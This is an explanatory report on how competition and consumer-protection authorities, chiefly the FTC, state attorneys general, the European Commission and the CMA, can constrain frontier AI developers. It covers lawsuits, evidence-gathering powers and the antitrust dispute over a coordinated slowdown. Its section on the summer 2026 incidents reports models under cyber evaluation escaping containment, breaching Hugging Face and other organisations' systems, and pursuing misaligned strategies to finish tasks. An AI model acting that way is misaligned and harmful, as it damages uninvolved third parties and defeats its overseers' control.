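# Using competition and consumer-protection powers to constrain frontier AI developers

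## The powers, the authorities and the conduct at issue

In autumn 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several US states used consumer-protection law against companies that build the most capable AI models, over the models' safety. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for evidence on a possible violation, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). By 17 October at least eight states were suing OpenAI under their own consumer laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). California also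 sued OpenAI in mid-November over how it develops and tests its models, as the state's Attorney General's Office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

Competition law covers agreements between rivals, abuse of market power and mergers, and consumer-protection law covers deceptive and unfair business practices towards consumers. The authorities that enforce these laws can demand documents, review mergers, sue, fine and impose binding orders. Although the laws are much older than frontier AI, authorities need no new statute to use these powers on a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But legislators wrote the laws to protect markets and buyers, and much of what worries people about frontier AI happens before there is a product or a buyer.

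### Competition law

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, share out customers or hold back output. The American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, and its European counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. An authority has to prove some understanding between the companies, so two developers that raise their prices in the same week, each for its own reasons, have not broken the law. Price-fixing is unlawful in the United States whatever its effect, while for many other agreements a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. If two developers agreed to hold back their next models for six months, an authority could examine the agreement under these rules even if safety were their only motive.

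The law on dominance covers what a powerful company does alone. A company may lawfully be large or win customers with a better product, but it may not use market power to shut out rivals. US law calls this monopolization, and EU law calls it abuse of dominance. The EU rule, Article 102 of the same treaty, also covers exploiting customers, for instance through unfair terms. If the owner of a leading messaging app barred rival chatbots from the app while promoting its own, it would risk a case for shutting out rivals.

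A monopolization or dominance case must first establish market power, which can be hard to prove against an AI developer. Fortune reported that the states that sued OpenAI in October claimed ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market. US courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market. European authorities can find dominance at a somewhat lower share, and the EU courts generally presume it at 50% or more.

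Merger review takes place before a deal is completed. In the United States and the EU, companies must notify authorities of deals above certain thresholds and wait for clearance. In Britain notification is voluntary, but the authority can call in a deal for examination. Reviewers assess whether the deal would substantially reduce competition. A partial stake can also trigger a review if it brings enough influence. For example, a cloud company that invested heavily in an AI developer and gained a say over its strategy might have to defend the investment.

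These rules apply only to agreements, abuses of market power and mergers. A model's attack on a stranger's computers is none of these, so a competition authority needs another reason to examine the developer.

### Consumer law

Consumer law bears more directly on safety than competition law does. In the United States, it rests on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bars companies from deceptive or unfair practices.

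The FTC's 1983 policy statement defines deception as a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead or that anyone lost money. Under this definition, it would be deceptive for a developer to advertise a chatbot as tested for risks to children if nobody had run the tests.

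Unfairness concerns what a company does, regardless of what it has said. Since 1994 the FTC Act has required the FTC to prove that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. Suppose a developer knew that its companion chatbot sometimes encouraged teenagers to harm themselves and did not fix the fault. The injury would be substantial. The company could still argue that parents could have prevented the use, or that the product's benefits to everyone else outweighed the harm, and the FTC would have to answer both points.

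European law defines unfairness more narrowly. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the British rules derived from it, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and distorts the average consumer's decisions, such as whether to buy or keep using a product. The European test does not require injury, which is the core of the American test. A dangerous product that its maker describes honestly therefore fits the American definition of unfairness more easily than the European one, and Europe regulates such products mainly through product-safety law.

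### Who holds the powers

In the United States, the FTC enforces both competition and consumer-protection law, but only through civil proceedings. It can sue in federal court or bring a case before its own administrative judge. Many of its cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to specified conduct, with penalties for breach. The FTC can also issue 6(b) orders, which require companies to answer questions for an industry study even if it doesn't suspect any of them of a violation. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division also enforces federal competition law, and only it can prosecute price-fixing as a federal crime.

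State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer and competition statutes and can also sue under federal antitrust law. They don't need the FTC's consent to do either. The officials who sued OpenAI in October included a Democrat in Arizona and a Republican in Iowa. Florida's attorney general had already asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI two days before the FTC confirmed its investigation, as Walker noted in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026).

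States can also combine consumer law with other doctrines. California based its suit on its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old ground for stopping conduct that endangers the community (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, first page). Private parties have some of the same rights to sue. Walker reported that a public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September over what it called an unfair business practice.

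In the European Union, competition and consumer-protection powers lie with different bodies. The European Commission enforces competition law across the Union, reviews the largest mergers, and can impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. It cannot fine a company for misleading consumers. National authorities do that, and the Commission coordinates them when a practice spreads across borders. Some national authorities, including Italy's competition authority, hold both kinds of power.

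The Commission also enforces the AI Act, which is separate from competition and consumer law. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), by December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic under the Act, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) holds nearly all of Britain's competition and consumer-protection powers. It handles agreements, dominance and mergers. Since April 2025 it has also been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law, and fine it, without going to court.

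South Korea's Fair Trade Commission, Australia's Competition and Consumer Commission and China's State Administration for Market Regulation handle both competition and consumer protection. Japan, India and Brazil have a separate agency for each.

| Authority | Main powers | Maximum financial sanction |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Competition, mergers, consumer law | No fine for a first breach of the general ban on deception and unfairness; just over $50,000 for each violation of an order or of certain rules |
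| US Justice Department, Antitrust Division | Competition, mergers, criminal cartel cases | For a company, $100 million or twice the gain or loss; for individuals, also up to ten years in prison |
| US state attorneys general | State consumer and competition law; federal antitrust suits | Varies; in California, $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law |
| European Commission | Competition, large mergers | 10% of worldwide yearly turnover |
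| National consumer authorities in the EU | Consumer law | In coordinated cross-border cases, a ceiling of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Competition, mergers, consumer law | 10% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| Japan Fair Trade Commission | Competition, mergers | For cartels, a basic rate of 10% of affected sales |
| Korea Fair Trade Commission | Competition, mergers, consumer law | A percentage of affected sales |
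| Competition Commission of India | Competition, mergers | 10% of average yearly turnover over three years; more for cartels |
| Brazil's Administrative Council for Economic Defence | Competition, mergers | 20% of yearly turnover in the line of business concerned |
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission | Competition, mergers, consumer law | Through the courts, can reach 30% of turnover during the breach |
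| China's State Administration for Market Regulation | Competition, mergers, consumer law | For competition cases, 10% of the previous year's sales; two to five times as much in especially serious cases |

The largest penalties are mostly available under competition law, which has the weakest connection with safety. Britain and Australia are exceptions. The CMA can fine a company as heavily for misleading consumers as for joining a cartel. The FTC, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, cannot fine a company at all for a first breach of its general ban. The low figure for California is somewhat misleading because a court may count violations by the number of people affected.

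### The incidents of summer 2026

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI and Anthropic test whether it can carry out cyberattacks. They run these tests in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a model away from outside computers. In July 2026 both companies disclosed that models under test had entered other organisations' systems.

The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026) says that Hugging Face reported a security incident in mid-July, and that OpenAI said on 21 July that its own pre-release models had caused it during an evaluation. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own. According to California, OpenAI itself said that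 it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

OpenAI at first treated the episode as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* instead says that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, ones at odds with what their developers wanted, to solve hard tasks. The company calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind it has found from its models and attributes it mainly to a research model kept for internal use.

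Anthropic responded by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, of 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic they had not detected anything, and the company was still trying to reach the third, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

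The cause differed from that in OpenAI's case. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left them connected to the open internet, while Claude's instructions described a simulation with no connection. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The same post mentions a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reported on 4 August. In that case, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

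Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) added a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity. A week later, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). In November, California wrote in its complaint that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

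These counts are hard to compare because Anthropic's four are cases of unauthorised access to somebody else's systems, whereas an agent can escape control in testing without touching any outside system. Nearly all the figures come from the companies' searches of their own records. Outsiders could not easily have produced them, since two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed.

### Five kinds of safety-relevant conduct

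The term "AI safety" is too broad for judging what an authority can do, because a legal power that covers one kind of conduct may not cover another. A developer's safety-relevant conduct is what it says and does about dangerous behaviour by its models. It can be divided into five kinds: public claims, product safeguards, internal testing and containment, incident reporting, and the pace of development.

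Public claims are statements about safety in advertisements, blog posts, technical reports and interviews. They include a developer's safety framework, which is its published policy on how it will test for and guard against severe risks. Arizona based its October case on such claims, as its Attorney General's Office indicates in the title *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The states allege that OpenAI led people to believe that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. California makes a similar allegation about OpenAI's assurances that it monitors its models and tests them in secure environments.

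Product safeguards are the protections in a model offered to customers: refusals of dangerous requests, age limits, filters and checks for misuse. In August OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of these protections did not work as intended, Fortune reported. Outsiders can check these safeguards by using the product, and the person injured when they fail is usually a consumer in the ordinary legal sense.

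Neither is true of internal testing and containment, which covers how a developer runs models it has not yet released or never means to release, including how well the sandbox is sealed, who watches the model and how quickly anyone can stop it. Anthropic says it is standard to run cybersecurity tests without the safeguards used on released models, because the aim is to see what the model can do. Containment then has to prevent the harm that those safeguards would otherwise prevent. If it fails, the victim may be a company like Hugging Face that bought nothing from the developer, and consumer-protection law does not obviously apply.

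Incident reporting concerns whom a developer tells when something goes wrong, how soon and how fully. It differs from public claims because a company can fail to report an incident without saying anything false. It also includes reporting inside the company. In September, OpenAI announced six new incidents and a new process for raising safety issues internally. According to Curi, a White House task force co-chaired by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced in October that the whole industry must report incidents immediately and remedy them.

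The pace of development means how fast a company trains and releases more capable models, and how ready it is to stop. Walker reported that on 28 September OpenAI announced a halt to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model, which had done poorly in safety tests. Such a decision raises a question under the law on agreements only if a company makes it jointly with a rival. Halting a release is a smaller step than halting development, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. California's complaint is partly about the speed of OpenAI's internal development. The state alleges that OpenAI kept putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

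## Five views on what these powers can do for AI safety

California's suit against OpenAI depends on the disputed idea that laws written for ordinary businesses already cover how a developer tests a dangerous model. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, wants authorities to use the laws they have. Others think severe risks need their own statute, and some think competition law does harm by keeping rivals from slowing down together. Critics of the large developers answer that competition protects the public and that exemptions from competition law would protect incumbents. Others distrust the officials, who might use broad powers for political ends or without understanding the technology. Most people hold more than one of these views.

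### Enforce the laws that exist

Bonta took his position in January 2025, well before the Hugging Face intrusion, when he issued two legal advisories on AI. One covered California's consumer-protection, civil-rights, competition and privacy laws. He said existing state laws "apply to both the development and use of AI", according to National Law Review's *California Attorney General Issues Two Advisories Summarizing Law Applicable to AI* (2025). The word "development" matters because an authority that can act only on products already on sale cannot act on a model that escapes during testing.

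In its November 2026 complaint, the California Attorney General's Office argues that AI companies, like any business, must develop their products safely and within the law, and that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from the companies' "unsafe experiments". By the same reasoning, California's public-nuisance claim does not depend on Hugging Face having been OpenAI's customer, just as a factory that poisons a river has to stop even if nobody downstream bought its goods. The states that sued OpenAI in October also relied on general consumer laws.

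The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, had tried the same approach at the federal level three years earlier. On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, CAIDP asked the FTC to act against the company. In the complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), it called GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety" and objected that nobody had independently assessed the model before its release. Much of the evidence came from OpenAI, which had acknowledged dangers such as weapons proliferation and cyberattacks. CAIDP argued that releasing a product despite knowing of such risks broke section 5 of the FTC Act and ignored the FTC's guidance on AI products. Because the guidance is not binding, the complaint had to succeed on section 5.

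CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate, to stop further commercial releases of GPT models until safeguards were in place, and to write rules for the generative AI industry. When the group filed, its president, Marc Rotenberg, said the FTC "has a clear responsibility" to prohibit unfair and deceptive practices. The European consumer organisation BEUC called on European authorities to step in at the same time (Meyer, *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*, 2023). BEUC wanted them to act quickly because the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, which would take years to apply.

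The FTC was slow to respond. In May 2023 a CAIDP fellow told the commissioners at a public meeting that they had not acknowledged the complaint, according to the chronology in CAIDP's *In the Matter of OPEN AI (Federal Trade Commission 2023)*. CAIDP filed a supplement on 10 July that listed investigations of OpenAI in other countries, and shortly afterwards newspapers reported that the FTC had opened one too. CAIDP says the FTC's questions closely followed its complaint. The topics do overlap, but that doesn't prove the complaint caused the investigation. In November CAIDP filed another 37 pages, still asking for an order. The FTC never halted GPT-4, and OpenAI went on to release many more models.

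Even so, the agency agreed with CAIDP about the FTC's powers. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books" (The Washington Times, 2023). *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (Klarman and Conner, 2024) called vigorous enforcement of existing law the one starting point everyone seems to agree on.

### Write a statute for severe risks

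The most thorough study of the American powers is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for Law & AI. It examines whether the US government could track and license advanced chips and the creation and release of frontier models without new legislation, and its short answer is "no". It then ranks the available laws by usefulness. The FTC's consumer-protection powers are fifth among the promising ones, behind laws on defence production, export controls, economic emergencies and federal funding. Antitrust law is in the less promising group.

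They did think the FTC could do a good deal. In its data-security cases, the agency had argued that it was unfair for a company to neglect reasonable protection of its customers' data. Nearly all the companies settled, agreeing to adopt specified security practices and submit to outside audits. In some privacy cases, companies also had to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. If courts accepted that releasing a model without proper safety practices was also unfair, the FTC could impose similar terms on AI developers. It could act before an injury occurred, and it might even act against a developer whose model criminals had foreseeably misused.

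Bullock and colleagues still regarded this as a "stop-gap measure". The FTC would have to act against one company at a time, whereas a licence requirement binds every developer before it releases anything. They also cited commentators who considered unfairness an "awkward tool" for dangers the FTC has not traditionally dealt with, such as weapons development.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies, has pointed out that after-the-fact enforcement often begins with bad press, an outside audit, a whistleblower or consumer complaints. This is a further weakness, because a test inside a laboratory generates few such signals compared with a chatbot used by millions of people.

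The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks the debate focuses too much on what the rules should be and too little on how to make and apply them. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents, and "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators to do the detailed oversight. Consumer law is no substitute for a register, because an FTC order binds the company that receives it but doesn't show officials which other models exist.

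Some developers want a statute as well. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The main argument against waiting for such a law is that it could take years, as Bullock and colleagues conceded.

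### Let rivals slow down together

Three months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Competition law may forbid such a slowdown. Amodei wanted it because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face intrusion had shown how a large group of agents could attack targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

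He had not thought a slowdown worthwhile in 2023, when others called for one, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about how to control stronger ones. He now believes that researchers could put an extra year or two to good use. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
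- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
- Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The antitrust problem comes from the agreement between companies. Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

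The case for joint action is that a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites the 2023 open letter that asked all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer stopped, since none could be confident that the others would. A pause that companies kept to would need firm commitments, a way to check on rivals and a penalty for cheating, but these would also prove an unlawful agreement in court. Felstead adds that a company's lawyers may advise against joining even a pause they could defend, because the defence could take years and losing would mean paying triple damages.

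This concern predates the current models. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield argued in *AI & Antitrust* (2021) that cooperation between AI companies could make their systems safer but look anticompetitive, and they suggested ways to reduce the conflict.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shares part of Amodei's diagnosis. After the July intrusion, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). But he replied to Amodei that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Four subscribers to AI services evidently disagree. They sued within days, citing Amodei's request and Altman's reply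 as evidence of an illegal agreement (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

### Keep the developers competing

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay appeared, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded to the idea of an exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Ferguson objected to companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. In his view they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". A large developer can afford the lawyers and testers that new rules require, and a start-up may not be able to. An exemption would also allow the large developers to stop competing with one another. By October the Trump administration was describing the exemption request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump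 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a research centre that generally favours light regulation, told the White House science office that prescriptive regulation falls hardest on smaller firms and that existing statutes already deal with most harms from AI. The word "most" matters because the dispute over frontier models is largely about rare and severe harms.

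Opposition also comes from people who want tougher control of the industry. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse", though they too propose a structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not want the industry to police itself, but he also does not think competition will keep anyone safe. He agrees with Amodei that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

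Khan and the AI Now Institute oppose concentrated power and favour strong enforcement. Khan said that AI was not exempt from the law, and mentioned collusion as well as deception. In 2023, two former FTC officials, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, argued on behalf of the AI Now Institute that the agency could apply both antitrust and consumer law to generative AI without new legislation.

The divide between the two camps shows in Amodei's essay, where he writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". For Amodei, this makes the plan realistic, because no company will agree to fall behind. To a competition lawyer, it can look like an offer to preserve the leaders' positions by agreement.

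Even if the suspicion is justified, the danger may still be real. A company can profit from a slowdown that the public also needs. Competition rewards a developer for pleasing its customers, but gives it much less reason to protect strangers whose computers its models might attack.

### Limit the officials' discretion

Officials have a good deal of freedom in deciding what counts as "unfair" or "deceptive". TechFreedom, a think tank wary of government regulation, asked in a filing to the White House science office for the FTC to explain in advance how it will apply these terms to AI (TechFreedom (2025)). One of its lawyers, Andy Jung, objected to the FTC's habit of calling its settlements on new technologies a "common law" (TechFreedom). Judges make common law, whereas a company may settle simply to end an expensive investigation. An agency that treats its settlements as precedents can therefore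 widen its powers without persuading a court. The data-security settlements that Bullock and colleagues offer as a model for AI safety are open to this objection.

Another worry is that officials could use these powers politically, harassing a developer that has fallen out with the government or going easy on one that is in favour. The Associated Press reported that President Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", and Ferguson said in his September talk that Trump would set the federal government's AI policy. In June 2026, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct supervision of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division without a formal announcement or Senate consultation. The change alarmed observers, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. State attorneys general are no less political, since voters elect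 most of them and many later seek higher office.

Even well-founded enforcement could do damage if the public saw it as partisan. Bullock and colleagues warned in 2024 that the FTC's "increasingly politically divisive reputation" might turn AI safety into a partisan issue and make it harder to pass legislation.

Some advocates of enforcement also doubt the government's technical competence. Merve Hickok of CAIDP told Congress in March 2023 that the country lacked "the expertise in government" to manage AI's consequences, three weeks before her organisation asked the FTC to halt GPT-4. According to Felstead, Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release.

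### Which views fit together

One can easily support both enforcement now and a statute later. CAIDP called for new laws ten days before it filed its complaint. In *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Center for American Progress urges agencies to use every tool they have and accepts that new risks will sometimes need new federal responses. The two aims conflict only if lawsuits give legislators a reason to do nothing or make a statute politically harder to pass, as Bullock and colleagues feared.

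A statute could also remove most of the conflict between competition law and a slowdown. Felstead points out that if Congress required developers to stop at defined levels of capability, those that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with one another. Amodei has moved in this direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the principles for legislation in Amodei's follow-up essay include a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

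Without a statute, supporters of a joint slowdown and defenders of competition disagree most sharply about a broad antitrust exemption and are closer on narrower ones. Felstead opposes giving AI companies a "general dispensation from antitrust law" and wants a limited mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

Bonta's position is harder to reconcile with TechFreedom's. Consumer law can cover an unreleased model only if a court reads the law broadly, and critics of official discretion want to prevent broad readings. Detailed guidance would help companies understand what the law requires, but it would quickly become outdated. For example, few people in 2023 would have thought to write a rule about hundreds of agents escaping from a test.

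### The questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that the record of actual cases can help to answer:

- Can an authority find out what happens inside a developer? Bonta and the FTC rely on subpoenas, which usually follow an incident. Amodei and Hadfield want evaluators or registers in place beforehand.
- Does merger review cover the deals through which large technology companies finance AI developers, and would blocking such a deal make any model safer? People who blame the race between developers for the danger have reason to doubt it.
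- Can an authority hold a developer to its public claims about safety, many of which are vague or concern the future?
- Does the law protect people who never bought anything from the developer, and does it apply to models that the developer never sells? California's case depends heavily on the answer.
- Are fines and orders strong enough to influence companies with so much to gain? Anthropic, by Karpf's account, boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion.
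- Does competition law prevent useful cooperation, or does it mainly make companies' lawyers cautious? Amodei asked for a waiver, while Altman and Miller think that much can go ahead without one.
- What would a law written for frontier AI add? Hadfield expects it to supply machinery that general law lacks, and the International Center for Law & Economics expects costs that keep small firms out.
- Are the agencies independent and skilled enough to use their powers well, and would a new regulator be any better?

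## Whether authorities can obtain evidence about safety

Most of what outsiders know about the incidents of summer 2026 comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. An authority that wants to check what the companies have said needs records such as test logs, transcripts of what the models did, and warnings from staff. In the United States, the FTC can demand these records for an industry study or for an investigation of a possible violation.

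### How the FTC's demands work

For studies, the FTC uses 6(b) orders. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency require companies to report in writing on their business, conduct and management. Staff draft the questions, and the commissioners vote on whether to send them. The FTC usually chooses nine companies or fewer, because another federal law requires approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more the same questions. If the answers point to a violation, the agency can use them in a case.

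Before the agency can issue a civil investigative demand, the commissioners must pass a resolution that describes the subject and authorises compulsory demands. A commissioner must then sign each demand and cannot delegate this to staff. In November 2023 the commissioners passed a ten-year resolution on AI products and services, so one commissioner's signature is enough to issue a new demand to an AI company. Each demand must state what conduct the agency is investigating and which law that conduct may break. It can require documents, electronic records, physical objects and written answers. Unlike a 6(b) order, it can also require people to testify in person under oath.

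Neither instrument allows the FTC to search a company's offices. The company looks for the material itself and hands it over, so officials have to know what to ask for. A demand for records of "security incidents" might miss an escape that engineers had logged as a failed test. The company can usually interpret a demand narrowly without committing a crime, although lying in its reply would be one.

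A company that objects must first discuss the demand with FTC staff, and many disputes are resolved at this stage with fewer questions or a later deadline. It can then petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. The petition and the ruling become public, which discourages companies that want to keep an investigation quiet from petitioning. If the company loses and still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance.

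Judges rarely refuse to enforce an agency's demand for information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information, even out of mere "official curiosity", if the demand is within its authority, not too vague and reasonably relevant. In August 2025, however, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. The FTC appealed.

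The agency may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information it obtains, and the public cannot get investigation files through freedom-of-information requests. It may publish a study's findings in a form that does not reveal an individual company's secrets. It may also give material to Congress, and to other law-enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential.

### Europe and Britain

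The European Commission has stronger powers in competition cases. It can ask a company to provide information voluntarily or require it to do so. Its officials can also arrive unannounced at a company's premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff about what they find. A company can challenge these measures in the EU's General Court but must normally comply in the meantime. In June 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances, which makes scents and flavourings, €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection.

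The Commission can use these powers only to enforce competition law, so it could not use them just to investigate a containment failure. Its inspectors also cannot enter a developer's headquarters in San Francisco, though they can enter its office in Dublin. National consumer authorities have their own powers to demand documents and inspect premises.

Britain's CMA can demand documents and answers in competition, merger and consumer cases, and in market studies, which resemble 6(b) studies. In some cases it can also search premises. A company that ignored a CMA demand used to risk a fixed penalty of £30,000 and up to £15,000 a day. A 2024 law replaced those sums with percentages of turnover.

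| Demand | Is a suspected violation needed? | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| FTC 6(b) order | No | Roughly $700 a day after a notice of default; contempt of court if a judge has ordered compliance |
| FTC civil investigative demand | A possible violation | None until a judge orders compliance, then contempt of court |
| European Commission binding request or inspection | Yes, except in an inquiry into a whole sector | Up to 1% of worldwide yearly turnover, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay |
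| CMA information notice | Not in a market study | Up to 1% of worldwide yearly turnover, plus up to 5% of daily turnover for each day of delay |

For a developer with annual sales of $40 billion, 1% is $400 million. The FTC's daily charge would take more than 1,500 years to reach that sum, so in practice the agency relies on the courts.

### What earlier inquiries produced

The FTC's first known demand to a frontier AI developer became public through a leak in July 2023, when The Washington Post published a civil investigative demand that the agency had sent to OpenAI. The document ran to about 20 pages. The agency was investigating whether OpenAI had broken consumer law by mishandling personal data or exposing people to harm, such as false statements about them from ChatGPT. It asked how the company trained its models, what it did about invented answers and how it assessed risk before releasing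 a model. It also asked about a bug in March 2023 that had shown some users other people's chat titles and payment details.

With these questions, the FTC was already using consumer law to ask about work inside the laboratory, because that work affected a product on sale. OpenAI's answers have not become public, and the FTC does not appear to have brought a case from the investigation or announced that the investigation is closed.

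In January 2024 the FTC used a 6(b) study to examine partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. It sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had 45 days to reply. The study covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The FTC wanted the contracts, the reasons for the deals, and details of any influence the investors had over product releases.

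Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had obtained large equity stakes and rights to share in revenue. They had also obtained some rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, and the partners exchanged technical and business information that outsiders could not get. Staff warned that the deals could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and skilled engineers, and costly for the developers to change cloud provider.

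The study gave competition authorities unusual access to private contracts but produced little evidence about safety. An investor with a right to be consulted might urge a developer to delay a risky model or to rush its release. The published report does not show whether either has happened.

The FTC came closer to a safety study in September 2025. It sent 6(b) orders about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how they test for harm before and after release, how they protect children and enforce age limits, and how they make money from users' attention. It could compel answers without accusing the companies of wrongdoing. The FTC does not appear to have published findings yet. Its earlier study of social media and video services took almost four years, from the orders in December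 2020 to the report in September 2024.

The CMA worked faster by relying on information that companies gave voluntarily. In May 2023 it began a review of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other AI products. It published a first report that September. In an April 2024 update, it identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies. It proposed principles for the market, including access to computing power and data, choice for customers, and transparency about the risks and limits of models. The review helped officials understand who controlled the market. But the CMA left safety and security largely to other parts of government, so it did not test any developer's account of its own safeguards.

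### The FTC's 2026 investigation

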